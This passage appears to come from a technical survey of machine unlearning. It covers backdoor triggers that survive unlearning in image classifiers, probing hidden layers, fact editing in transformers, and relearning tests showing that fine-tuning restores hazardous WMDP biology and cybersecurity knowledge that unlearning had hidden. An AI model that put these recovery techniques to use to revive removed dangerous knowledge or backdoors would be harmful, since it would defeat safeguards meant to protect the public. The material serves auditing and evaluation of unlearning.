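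SalUn shows the opposite pattern for the warp. A new output layer brings the attack back to 80%, so the last hidden layer still represents the trigger, but the SalUn model relearns it no faster than a clean model does. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had predicted in writing that SalUn models would relearn at least as fast as models with an edited last layer, but they were slower for both the patch and the warp. SalUn would have seemed to remove the warp trigger if relearning were the only test, and the edit would have seemed to nearly remove the patch if only the last layer were probed.

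They also used the known poisoned images to search for the rest. They ranked the remaining training images by their activity along the directions that separate poisoned from clean images, discarded the top 675, and retrained from scratch. The search found 97% of the unknown patch images and all the blended ones, and after retraining, those attacks worked only 1.0% and 0.2% of the time, respectively. For these two triggers, the retrained models relearned the attack no faster than models that were never poisoned. The search found only 68% of the warped images, and that attack still worked 17% of the time.

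### Why output scores cannot settle the question

The backdoor survived in models that passed the output test. By the zero-weight construction of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the same can happen with any score based on a model's outputs. If h(x) is the last hidden layer of the original model, and g(x) = V h′(x) + b is a model that gives the desired answers, the enlarged model is

g̃(x) = V h′(x) + 0 · h(x) + b = g(x)

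g̃ scores the same as g even on a membership attack that only queries the model, or on a measure of distance from the retrained model's outputs, but a linear probe of g̃ can still read h. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built such a model for handwritten digits, and its outputs matched the retrained model's exactly.

Yong and colleagues give a proof that needs no extra neurons. Suppose the output layer multiplies the hidden activity h by a matrix W, and z is a direction for which Wz = 0. Adding z to the hidden activity of every forgotten item leaves the output unchanged, since W(h + z) = Wh, but a probe that measures activity along z can pick out the forgotten items. Ordinary classifiers have many such directions. ResNet-18 has 512 neurons in its last hidden layer, so with ten classes, at least 502 independent directions have no effect on the output.

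An even simpler example is to delete the output unit for the forgotten class, which leaves every hidden layer unchanged. The model can then never predict that class, so its forget accuracy is zero, and its accuracy on the other classes cannot fall.

Popular unlearning methods may come close to this. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) found in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* that several mainly break the match between the hidden layer and the output layer. Images of the forgotten class still form a distinct group in the hidden layer, but the output weights for that class no longer point towards it. Applying the same methods to the output layer alone gave similar forget and retain accuracy.

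The proof assumes that the model has room for additional features. If an auditor already knows the features and the outputs are a linear function of them, enough outputs determine all the weights. The proof also does not cover relearning tests, because they change the model instead of only querying it. In the enlarged model, the gradient for each zero weight is the output error multiplied by the activity of an old feature, so fine-tuning can start using the old features from the first step.

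### Comparing each layer with retrained models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues compare probe scores at every layer with the range for retrained models, because a method could leave information in a layer that nobody probes. They tested this on a small network made to forget the handwritten digit 3. Most of the 14 methods reached a forget accuracy of 0.6% or less, so it was hard to tell them apart by their outputs. One of the probes fits a linear map from the unlearned model's last hidden layer back to the original's, then measures how often the original output layer recognises a 3. Retrained models scored between 47% and 71%. Deleting the output unit scored 97%, the same as the original model, while the projection edits scored below 20% and so erased more than retraining would. No approximate method fell within the retrained range on every probe.

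Retrained models score above zero by an amount that depends on the experiment. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Gao and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognise one forgotten class. It scored 77% on a retrained model and 93% after SalUn, although SalUn's forget accuracy was 0%. Yong and colleagues ran a similar probe on the same dataset, and their retrained model scored only 45%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, Gao's retrained model scored 85%, compared with 78% after SalUn and 75% for the original model, so the probe gives no sign there that SalUn left more behind than retraining would. Probe scores therefore need to be compared with the score of a retrained model from the same experiment.

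Using one kind of probe is also not enough. Yong and colleagues tested SCRUB, which trains a model to disagree with its original version on the forget set and agree with it elsewhere. Their linear probe scored 46% on the SCRUB model, almost the same as on the retrained one. But a broader measure of similarity between hidden layers gave 0.52 for the SCRUB model, compared with about 0.78 to 0.84 for pairs of retrained models. Given five images of the forgotten class, the SCRUB model relearned the class in 4–5 passes, while the retrained models that succeeded needed 44–48. The faster relearning is hard to interpret, because the SCRUB model's accuracy on every other class had fallen to zero by then, so it may have learned to put every image in the forgotten class.

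Amnesiac, which had overshot the retrained reference in the membership attack, failed the linear probe with a score of 75%, yet none of its three runs relearned the class in the time allowed. SalUn showed the same pattern on the warp trigger, so information can be easy to read from a hidden layer without speeding up relearning.

Linear probes can also miss information that the next layer makes visible. In the digit experiment, a linear probe explained only 1.4% of the variation between forgotten and kept images at one edited layer, but 46% one layer later. To see how this can happen, suppose a neuron's activity is +1 or −1, equally often, for forgotten images and always 0 for the others. Both groups average zero, so a linear fit finds no difference. But if the next layer computes the absolute value of the activity, it separates the groups perfectly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that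 their edit limits what a linear probe can find at the edited layer, but they state that this guarantee doesn't extend to any other layer.

Even a perfect probe of every layer would miss some information, because probes measure the activity of neurons and not the weights behind it. For example, a neuron in a logic network might have weights of 1 from four variables and a bias of −3, so that it responds only when all four are true. Changing the bias to −10 stops it from responding to any input, so no probe of hidden activity can find the clause through this neuron. Ordinary fine-tuning can't reactivate it, because the gradient for a neuron that never responds is zero. Yet its four weights still encode the clause, and anyone who can read them can restore the rule by resetting the bias. Adler and colleagues have shown how to read clauses from weights mainly for networks with a single hidden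 layer, and their results for deeper networks are preliminary.

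## Facts that vanish from a transformer and come back

The logic networks and image classifiers each held one planted rule or trigger, but a language model holds a vast number of facts in places nobody chose. Researchers have found that its weights work in some ways like an associative memory, with keys that cue facts and values that supply the answers. In 2026 two groups used this comparison to study facts that a model loses while it learns others, and one group found that some lost facts came back without anyone teaching them again.

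### Feed-forward layers as keys and values

A transformer keeps a running vector for each position in a text, and every layer adds something to it. Attention layers bring in information from earlier positions. Feed-forward layers, also known as MLP layers, work on each position separately. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that a feed-forward layer computes

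FF(x) = Σ f(x·kᵢ) vᵢ

where x is the running vector and the sum covers the layer's hidden neurons. A neuron's incoming weights form a key kᵢ and its outgoing weights form a value vᵢ. This is the linear associator with one addition, the function f, which typically replaces negative matches with zero.

The formula alone doesn't show that the keys and values mean anything, so Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model and collected the 25 training passages that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students in language processing found at least one pattern in every neuron's passages. The passages often ended in the same word in the lower layers and more often shared a subject, such as television shows, in the upper layers.

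The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value's top word matched the next word of its key's top passage only up to 3.5% of the time, though chance would give 0.0004%. A typical input activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual neuron. The model combines many small memories to produce an answer, so deleting one neuron will rarely remove a fact.

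### Changing one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the layers that matter when a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and added noise to the subject's name. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then ran the noisy prompt again with one internal vector restored to its normal value, a method they call causal tracing. Restoring the vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Around that position, feed-forward layers contributed much more than attention layers.

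They tested this finding by rewriting facts. Their method, ROME, treats a feed-forward layer's outgoing matrix W as a linear associator. The key k* is the activity of all the hidden neurons when the model reads the subject's name, and v* is a new value that leads the model to give a different answer. The edit is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Here C is the sum of kkᵀ over the keys of a large sample of ordinary text. The edited matrix returns exactly v* for k*, and the factor C⁻¹ keeps the change small in directions that other keys use heavily. In the earlier two-key example, C⁻¹k₁ is the adjusted key d₁. Using this formula to make the fitted matrix return 3 for k₁ gives (5, 0), the same weights as retraining without k₁. In a simple case, then, such an edit can delete an association exactly if the editor knows which value retraining would have produced.

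When ROME edited 7,500 facts in GPT-2 XL one at a time, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original in practically every case, and in 96% of paraphrased prompts. For similar subjects that should not have changed, the true answer remained more probable 75% of the time, compared with 78% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reduced that figure to 40%. But ROME's edits work in only one direction. Changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is" does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a separate edit.

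### Where a fact sits and where to edit it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that causal tracing barely predicts where an edit will succeed, although the earlier successful edits had seemed to confirm that tracing finds where a fact is stored. The paper tested 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J knew. If tracing finds the storage site, editing a layer should work best for the facts that tracing places there. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits this model, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

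Tracing was little better at showing where to erase a fact. Hase and colleagues tried several kinds of edit, including one that lowered the probability of the true answer, and the tracing results never explained more than another 3.2% of the variation in edit success. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit to one layer can override the others. If so, the original information may remain in unedited layers even after a successful edit.

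Later work suggests that localization still has some use. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) argues that the feed-forward components involved in factual knowledge stay largely in place during further training, which would explain why unlearning methods that target them often do better than those that target random weights. For skills that depend on attention, the relevant components move too much for earlier localization to help. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) combines tracing with direct tests of the weights, such as transplanting them, and reports that the layers found this way matter for selectively removing a person's identity.

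Researchers can't easily tell which localization method is right, because they don't know where an ordinary model stores a fact. *LACUNA* (2026) avoids this problem by fixing the storage location before training the model on the data.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A fact may be spread over several of a transformer's layers. Attention weights can store facts too, although descriptions of attention as a memory usually concern the current text. In *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe attention's queries as cues, its keys as an index and its values as content, all computed from the prompt. When they swapped the values between two similar prompts, models tended to give the other prompt's answer. But the weights that compute those values are learned, and a transformer without feed-forward layers can memorize thousands of facts in them.

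The keys are also learned and depend on context, unlike the fixed patterns of a Hopfield network. The key for "Space Needle" depends on the preceding words, which is why Meng and colleagues average it over 50 short random openings. It also depends on all the earlier layers. Further training can change those layers and therefore the key, so a later layer may fail to return a fact that is still stored unchanged in its weights.

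A transformer passes each input through a fixed number of layers and does not settle into an energy minimum, so the results on energy valleys and basins of attraction don't apply to it. The linear part of the theory applies better. If training changes a weight matrix by Δ, the output for a key k changes by Δk, which depends on how much k overlaps with the keys used in training.

### Collapse, recovery and erosion

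Palit and colleagues used this linear part to study a strange kind of forgetting. They trained a small transformer on invented biographies until it recalled all of them. Each person had six attributes, such as a university and a work city. For each attribute, the researchers randomly split the possible answers into two halves, one for the 2,000 people in group A and the other for the 2,000 in group B. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's half, without showing it any of the old biographies again.

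In a version with both attention and feed-forward layers, recall of A fell to 53% after 30 steps, then rose to 93% while the model was still training only on new people. After that, it declined slowly to 75%. Palit and colleagues call these phases collapse, recovery and erosion. Recall of B barely changed during the collapse. When the new people had answers from both halves, recall of the old facts did not collapse and was still 94% after 1,000 steps.

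A version with only attention layers fell further, to 12%, but for 86% of A's facts, the correct answer still ranked first among the answers in A's half. Random ranking would put it first less than 2% of the time, because each half contained at least 60 answers. The model had kept almost all the information that distinguished one person in A from another, but it now ranked answers from the other half higher.

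### Why the old facts move together

Palit and colleagues reproduced all three phases in a two-layer associative memory. As in the earlier linear network, each key combines a direction μ, which all facts share at strength α, with a part specific to that fact. The first matrix turns a key into a hidden vector h. A normalization step then rescales h to a fixed length, as transformers do throughout, and the second matrix scores 32 possible answers. Set A, set B and the set of new facts each contain 128 facts, and α is 0.5.

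When gradient descent reduces the error on a new fact b, it also moves the hidden vector of every old fact a, in proportion to the overlap between their keys. That overlap is close to α for every pair. Averaged over the new facts, the movement is approximately

dhₐ/dt = −α δ̄

where δ̄ is the average error gradient of the new facts. The right-hand side doesn't depend on a, so all the old vectors move in the same direction at the same speed.

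This movement is large only if the errors on the new facts point in the same direction. At the start, the model spreads its guesses for the new keys over both halves of the answers, but all the correct answers for those keys are in one half. Training therefore shifts the model's guesses for the new keys towards that half, and its guesses for the old keys shift with them. At the lowest point, the model recalled 17% of A's facts, but for 93% of A's facts the correct answer still ranked first among the answers in its own half. B's facts mostly survive because the shift favours their half.

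Drawing the new answers from all 32 possibilities made the push towards one half ten times weaker, and only gradual forgetting remained. Reducing α slowed the collapse, and at α = 0 there is no shared direction through which it could happen.

### Why they come back

The equation above explains the collapse but not the recovery, which depends on normalization. Let s be the length of the common shift and σ the length of the part of a hidden vector that is specific to its fact. With some simplifying assumptions, Palit and colleagues find that

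ds/dt = α√d · σ(σγₛ − sγᵢ) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

where d is the number of values in the hidden vector. The term γₛ measures how much the shared direction favours the correct answers to the new facts over the model's current predictions. The term γᵢ measures the same thing for the fact-specific parts.

At first, γₛ is positive because moving towards the correct half helps. It soon drops to nearly zero because the shared direction can't choose between answers within that half. Meanwhile, γᵢ is negative because the fact-specific parts of the new facts still point to wrong answers. Normalization fixes the total length, so these parts shrink as the shared part grows. Shrinking them reduces the error, so s keeps growing.

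Once the model has learned the new facts individually, γᵢ becomes positive. The shift now obscures useful information, so training reduces the shift. The old facts moved along with the new ones, so they move back with them. Without normalization, the equation becomes ds/dt = αγₛ, which has no term to reduce the shift, and in simulations without it the old facts never recovered.

The recovery comes late because learning individual facts is slow. What all the new facts share enters every hidden vector with weight α = 0.5, while one fact's error enters its own vector with weight 1/128. A version of the equation without the simplifying assumptions predicted the length of the shift to within 1% of its range.

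Small random overlaps between the fact-specific parts of old and new keys cause erosion. They move each old fact in its own direction, and nothing in the equations moves it back. When the model got one of A's facts wrong, it gave the answer to the new fact with the closest key twice as often as the answer to a random new fact.

To separate the two processes, Palit and colleagues removed only the part of the weight change that acts on μ. When recall of A was at its lowest, this raised it from 17% to 100%. After about 1,000 steps, it raised recall from 55% to 91%, so by then some of the forgetting came from other changes.

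They also tested Hinton and Plaut's finding that retraining some old associations helps others. Mixing 16 of the 128 old facts into the new training data raised the lowest point in recall of the other old facts during training from 17% to 50%, but raised their recall at the end of training only from 54% to 62%. Retraining a few facts can counteract a shift common to all the old facts, but it does little to counteract changes specific to the facts that aren't retrained.

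### Removing the shift from trained models

Palit and colleagues measured how fine-tuning had changed each possible answer's score in the transformers, then subtracted the average change over A's facts about the same attribute. This raised recall at its lowest point from 53% to 99% in the version with feed-forward layers. The shift came from the weights that add content to the running vector. Restoring the attention value and output weights to their old settings removed about half of it, and restoring the feed-forward weights removed a similar share. The weights that determine where attention goes contributed 3%.

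The timing also fitted the theory. In the attention-only version, changing the learning rate or batch size moved the lowest point from step 34 to as late as step 100, but the model had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. That range is not universal, since with a quarter as many new people the model had learned 89% by the lowest point. The theory ties the reversal to the sign of γᵢ, and the accuracy at which that sign changes depends on the number of facts.

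These transformers were designed to meet the theory's conditions. For a test on real text, Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, and tracked 422 facts that it might already know. In one run, they taught it about invented people with randomly chosen employers, cities, countries and languages. In another, they taught it the manufacturers of real products. None of the newly taught answers began with the same token as the answer to a tracked fact.

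They then removed the top singular direction from the total change in each weight matrix since the start of fine-tuning. This direction is the single pattern that accounts for the largest share of the change, about 15% of its squared size in a typical matrix. Before fine-tuning, the model recalled 87% of the old facts. The table shows recall during fine-tuning, as trained and with that direction removed.

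| New facts | Step | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, direction removed | New facts, as trained | New facts, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random direction of the same size changed nothing. Removing the top direction also lowered recall of the new facts, but it did not merely return the model to an earlier stage of training. Palit and colleagues showed this by comparing edited and unedited models with equal recall of the new facts. For real products, when both models recalled 34% of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old ones and the unedited model 73%.

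The model partly recovered the old facts during training on invented people, but with real products its recall of them kept declining even after it had learned every new fact. Palit and colleagues attribute the continued decline to the information in product names. A car's name hints at a carmaker, so the shared direction remains useful and training never removes it. The two sets of facts differ in other ways too, and the experiment used only one pretrained model. But the edit restored most of the lost facts in both runs, which shows that facts that don't recover during training aren't necessarily gone.

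The edit is a way to study forgetting and not a practical attack, because it needs the original weights, and anyone who has those can run the original model.

Recall of the old facts also rose from 87% to about 93% in the first 25 to 30 steps, before it collapsed. Fine-tuning had taught the model to continue such sentences with an answer rather than some other phrase. For every fact it gained, the model had already ranked the correct answer first among the possible answers. A small early gain in a relearning test could come from the same effect.

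### When new keys resemble old ones

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) examined a slower kind of forgetting. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on a mixture of facts it knew and facts it didn't. Its accuracy on other known facts reached 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed near its peak.

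They then taught the model which countries many invented places belong to. Some names, such as "Bergadena", combined pieces of real place names, while others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Learning a million facts about places with name-like labels lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning a million with random identifiers lowered it by no more than 4. The model learned both sets completely. A shortage of storage space would have affected both cases, so it can't be the main explanation.

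Kaplan and colleagues also made intermediate kinds of names by replacing one or two pieces with random tokens. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how closely the model's internal vectors for each kind of name matched those for real cities. The closer the match, the more the model forgot after fine-tuning on 10,000 new facts with that kind of name.

| New names | Average cosine with real cities | Fall in accuracy (points) |
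|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

They explain this with the linear associator. One training step on a new fact changes the score of each answer to an old question by the product of two numbers. One depends on the answers, and the other is the overlap ρ between the new key and the old one. Over many new facts, the random part of these changes grows with the square root of

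S = Σ ρ²

Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece, while learning the same about a random identifier has less effect. Forgetting becomes likely when this push is large compared with the old answer's lead over the next most likely answer.

The formula gets one comparison wrong if taken literally. With a million random identifiers and an average cosine of 0.45, S is at least 200,000. With 10,000 name-like keys, S can't exceed 10,000, even if every cosine were 1. The identifiers should therefore have caused more forgetting, but they caused less. The raw cosine probably includes a large component shared by all the keys, which may have done little damage in this experiment. The new answers were spread evenly over many countries, so their pushes along the shared direction would mostly cancel, as they did when Palit and colleagues drew new answers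 from both halves. Forgetting would then depend only on the new keys' extra resemblance to particular old keys.

The two accounts therefore describe different parts of forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues found that the internal vectors for old places had shifted relative to one another, which resembles erosion more than collapse. But they measured forgetting by the model's answers, and note that some of it may be a failure of recall rather than a loss of knowledge.

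Penalising changes in the model's output probabilities relative to an earlier copy of the model greatly reduced the forgetting. In the experiment with real facts, accuracy on known facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned almost as many new facts. Penalising the size of the weight changes helped much less, because it doesn't distinguish between changes that affect similar keys and changes that don't.

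### What this suggests for deliberate unlearning

These experiments concern accidental forgetting, so applying them to unlearning is an inference. The mathematics suggests that an unlearning method will mostly hide facts if it moves many of them together, but can erode them if it changes each one separately.

Training a model to answer "I don't know" to every question about a subject is likely to shift the facts together, because the questions are similar, so their keys probably share a large part, and the new answers are all the same. But more of the same training might not bring the facts back. In the experiment with invented people, training undid the shift because the model had to learn a different answer for each person. A model that refuses can give the same answer to every question, so the shared direction keeps helping, as it did with real products. An unlearned model could therefore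 keep refusing throughout a long training run and still hold all the facts. Gradient ascent could also cause a common shift if the forgotten answers are of the same kind, such as cities, because it lowers the scores of all of them.

Giving each forgotten question its own random wrong answer is more likely to change facts separately. It should also have a stronger effect than accidental erosion, because it trains on the forgotten keys themselves instead of relying on small overlaps with other keys. But by the account of Kaplan and colleagues, these changes would also damage retained facts with similar keys, so thorough erosion may destroy more knowledge that the developer wants to keep. An eroded fact may also leave a trace, since the correct answer may still rank well above chance even when a wrong one scores higher.

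An auditor could look for traces of a removed fact by checking where the model ranks the correct answer among plausible alternatives of the same kind, not just which answer it ranks first. If unlearning only made the model favour refusals over all cities, for example, the cities would stay in largely the same order. As with other tests, the auditor needs to compare the result with that of a model retrained without the fact.

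## Relearning tests on language models

Accidental forgetting can hide a language model's facts without erasing them. Relearning tests check whether deliberate unlearning has the same weakness.

### Two benchmarks

TOFU is a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, with 20 questions for each. A researcher fine-tunes a model on all of them and then applies an unlearning method to 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors are invented, the starting model knows nothing about them, so the researcher can make the retrained reference with little compute by fine-tuning another copy of that model on the remaining authors only. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unlearning That Lasts* that many of the questions are yes-or-no, so a model that has forgotten everything can still get them right half the time by guessing.

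The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) estimates how much a model knows that could help someone misuse biology or computer security. Models pick up this knowledge in pretraining, their first training on huge amounts of general text. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) count 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity in *Beyond forgetting*. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The forget sets consist of research papers and code repositories. Retraining a reference model is usually too expensive. The target is also vaguer than in TOFU because it is a body of knowledge rather than a list of documents.

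### Two methods

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because the error on the forget set can grow without limit, and long runs often wreck the model. Negative preference optimization (NPO) adds a brake. It minimises the average over the forget set of

(2/β) log(1 + rᵝ), where r = π(x)/π₀(x)

Here π(x) is the probability that the current model gives to a text x, π₀(x) is the probability that the original model gave it, and β is a setting. Differentiating with respect to log π(x) gives the strength of the push against the text, 2rᵝ/(1 + rᵝ). The strength starts at 1, as in gradient ascent, and shrinks as the text becomes less likely. With β = 0.1, it is 0.77 once the text is 100 times less likely than it was originally, and 0.18 at ten billion times. Long texts reach such ratios quickly because their probability is a product over many tokens. The formula depends only on the text's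 probability, so training can make the text unlikely without removing the information from the model.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the hidden layers. The researcher picks a random direction u once and trains the model to minimise

‖h − cu‖²

for every token of the forget set, where h is the running vector at one layer and c is a fixed length. A second term keeps the vectors for retained text where they were. Later layers then receive nearly the same meaningless vector for every dangerous text and can do little with it. The usual version changes feed-forward weights in only three layers, so any facts in the later layers' weights stay there. In this respect RMU resembles the edit that blocked a backdoor partway through an image classifier.

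### A stricter standard of evidence

Researchers knew early on that fine-tuning on the forget set quickly restores the forgotten answers, but the model might just be learning them again from that data. Two papers from 2024 ruled out this explanation. In one, Shengyuan Hu and colleagues unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel, then fine-tuned the model on machine-written descriptions of the characters containing general facts such as Harry's date of birth. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* recounts that the model reproduced the passage, although the new data did not contain it.

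Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger split the forget set into two parts, unlearned both, retrained the model on the first and tested it on the second. This applies the design of the free-lunch experiments to deliberate forgetting. Deeb and Roger chose facts that share as little information as possible, such as the dates of unrelated events. If the facts had all been about one battle, a model retrained on the commanders and the date could have guessed the countries and the war, and a rise in accuracy would show only that the model can reason. With independent facts, knowing some doesn't help with the rest, so a clear rise on the second part means that the weights still held those answers. According to Xiao and colleagues, the recovery rates in Deeb and Roger's work were more than 88%.

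### Retraining some forgotten facts

Linear theory predicts that retraining a few items will restore many others if unlearning shifted all their answers in the same way and their keys share a component. Xiao and colleagues repeated Deeb and Roger's design on Llama-3.1-8B, retraining on 80% of each forget set and testing on the other 20%. The table gives accuracy in per cent. MLP Breaking trains feed-forward layers to produce outputs at right angles to their original ones.

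| Forget set | Method | Original | Unlearned | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, cybersecurity | RMU | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | MLP Breaking | 57.6 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| WMDP, biology | RMU | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| WMDP, biology | MLP Breaking | 64.0 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| Dates of events | RMU | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 |
| Dates of events | MLP Breaking | 68.4 | 27.0 | 51.5 |

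Retraining recovered between 59% and 94% of the lost accuracy. Before retraining, both methods had reduced the model's accuracy nearly to chance on most of these sets, so the unlearning looked successful judging only by the model's answers.

Singh and colleagues report a very different result for their own method, JensUn. They wrote 100 questions on five little-known historical topics, such as the Cod Wars between Britain and Iceland, which a 3-billion-parameter Llama model had learned about in pretraining. JensUn trains the model to answer "No idea" to these questions and to keep its original output probabilities on 400 related ones. A fact counts as remembered if the model answers any of many rewordings of its question correctly, which makes this a stricter test of unlearning than usual. By this measure, the original model got 76% of the facts right and the unlearned model got none.

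They then retrained the unlearned model on two of the topics and tested it on the 60 questions about the other three. It answered 3 of them after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. At its original rate it would have answered about 46. They also retrained it within a single topic of 20 questions. Retraining on 2 of these restored none of the other 18, retraining on 5 restored 1 of the other 15, and retraining on 10 restored 1 of the other 10.

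This is hard to reconcile with the expectation that teaching a model one refusal for everything shifts all the facts together. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* reports that methods that train refusals are far more vulnerable to relearning than other methods. But training towards a refusal cannot be the whole explanation. Singh and colleagues also tested KL-Div, which trains towards a refusal with a more common measure of error, and much of what it had hidden came back after fine-tuning.

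The two methods differ most at the start of unlearning. If q is the probability that the model gives to the next word of the refusal, Singh and colleagues prove that the size of the gradient on the output scores is 2(1 − q) for KL-Div and q(1 − q) log((1 + q)/q) for JensUn. With q = 0.001, these are about 2 and 0.007. KL-Div therefore applies a large gradient while the term that protects retained answers is still zero and cannot counteract it. JensUn starts with a small gradient, and the two terms stay in balance. In a linear network, holding similar retained answers fixed forces the weight change to rely on what is specific to each forgotten item, which makes the change harder to reverse by retraining on other items. That may be what happened here, but no one has tested it.

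The lack of recovery also does not prove that the facts are gone, as the linear network with shrunken weights showed. Singh and colleagues did not look for the facts in the hidden layers, and they ran the test with forgotten topics only on JensUn.

### Fine-tuning on data that was never forgotten

In a linear network, training on other data restores forgotten items only if unlearning also left errors on that data. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models either on 200 general-knowledge questions unrelated to the five topics or on the retain set. The second column of the table shows how many percentage points unlearning took off accuracy on held-out retain questions. The other columns show the percentage of forgotten facts that the model knew. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

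| Method | Damage to retained answers | Unlearned | After unrelated questions | After retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 13.3 | 2 | 51 | 53 |
| KL-Div | 8.8 | 1 | 40 | 51 |
| JensUn | 4.1 | 0 | 3 | 23 |
| RMU | 1.0 | 12 | 14 | 24 |

Fine-tuning on the retain set restored more of the forgotten answers for methods that had done more damage to retained ones. The increases were 51, 50, 23 and 12 points, from the most damaging method to the least. The linear theory predicts this pattern, but four methods are too few to establish it. JensUn resisted relearning better with twice as much unlearning, and only 3% of the facts were available after either kind of fine-tuning.

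Dang and colleagues studied close relatives of RMU, one of which adds the same vector to every hidden vector of the forget set instead of moving them all to one point. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles restored none of the WMDP knowledge, while a small number of papers from the forget set, or from the same field, restored it fully. But Wikipedia articles had also served as the retain set, so the unlearned model behaved almost normally on them and fine-tuning had little error to correct. The result fits the linear theory well, but other unrelated data, on which the model's behaviour had changed, might have had an effect.

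RMU looks much weaker on TOFU. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned unlearned models on retained authors, forgotten authors, or both. They measured extraction strength, a score from 0 to 1 for how much of an answer the model can reproduce. The figures below are for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged over three forget-set sizes.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Retained authors | Forgotten authors | Both |
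|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.153 | 0.401 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.197 | 0.331 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.742 |
| Never taught | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.071 |

Training on retained authors alone nearly quadrupled the RMU model's score. In a model three times as large, the same training raised the score only from 0.054 to 0.123, but training on both retained and forgotten authors raised it to 0.755. One reason these results differ from those of the WMDP experiments may be that TOFU's questions about retained and forgotten authors are so similar in form.

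The results for the gradient-ascent model also fit the linear account. Unlearning had cut its general usefulness score from about 0.6 to 0.2. Training on retained authors brought the score back to 0.6, and some of the forgotten answers returned too.

### The part that all the answers share

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* directly tested how the form of the fine-tuning data affects relearning. The researchers made a model forget ten TOFU authors and then asked it for each author's full name, giving the place and date of birth. They compared fine-tuning on other questions about the same authors, with the names included, to fine-tuning on questions that asked for different authors' full names in the same words. When the model had been unlearned with 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about the same authors restored no names, while a few updates on the similarly worded questions restored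 many.

The similarly worded questions contain none of the forgotten names, and the researchers accepted only the exact full name, so the model cannot have learned or guessed the answers and must have retained them.

The researchers explain this by separating each answer into a template, such as "The full name of the author is", and the name itself. Unlearning made the template words much less likely but affected the names less. Fine-tuning on sentences with the same template made the template likely again, and the names came back too. Questions in the same form also produced gradients closer to those of the forgotten questions than questions about the same people did. In terms of the linear network, the questions' keys overlap heavily, and unlearning had mostly changed the part that the answers share.

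They make a broader claim on weaker evidence. An earlier benchmark study had concluded that recovery depends on how closely the fine-tuning data match the forgotten topic. The researchers noticed that the data sets closely related to that topic had received more training steps than the others. With equal steps, most of the advantage disappeared, and in one test the placeholder text "Lorem ipsum" worked about as well as text on the forgotten subject. This comparison measured recovery with ROUGE-L, which counts the words that two texts share in the same order. Singh and colleagues show that such a score can be badly misleading. Against the reference "The capital of France is Paris", it gives 0.83 to the false sentence "The capital of France is Marseille" and 0.5 to the true sentence "Paris is the capital of France". A model could therefore seem to have recovered the facts when it had recovered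 only its usual phrasing.

If uniform wording makes unlearning shallow, varied wording should help. The researchers had another model reword the forget questions in many ways before unlearning. After 50 steps, fine-tuning on similarly worded questions no longer restored any names, and the model's average score on retained authors was 0.31 instead of 0.16. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) similarly conclude from their analysis that later fine-tuning reverses a trained behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, more strongly if the model learned it from less varied data. Their experiments with safety training were consistent with this. But varied wording is not enough by itself. Singh and colleagues trained every method on five rewordings of each question, and about half the facts unlearned with GradDiff still came back.

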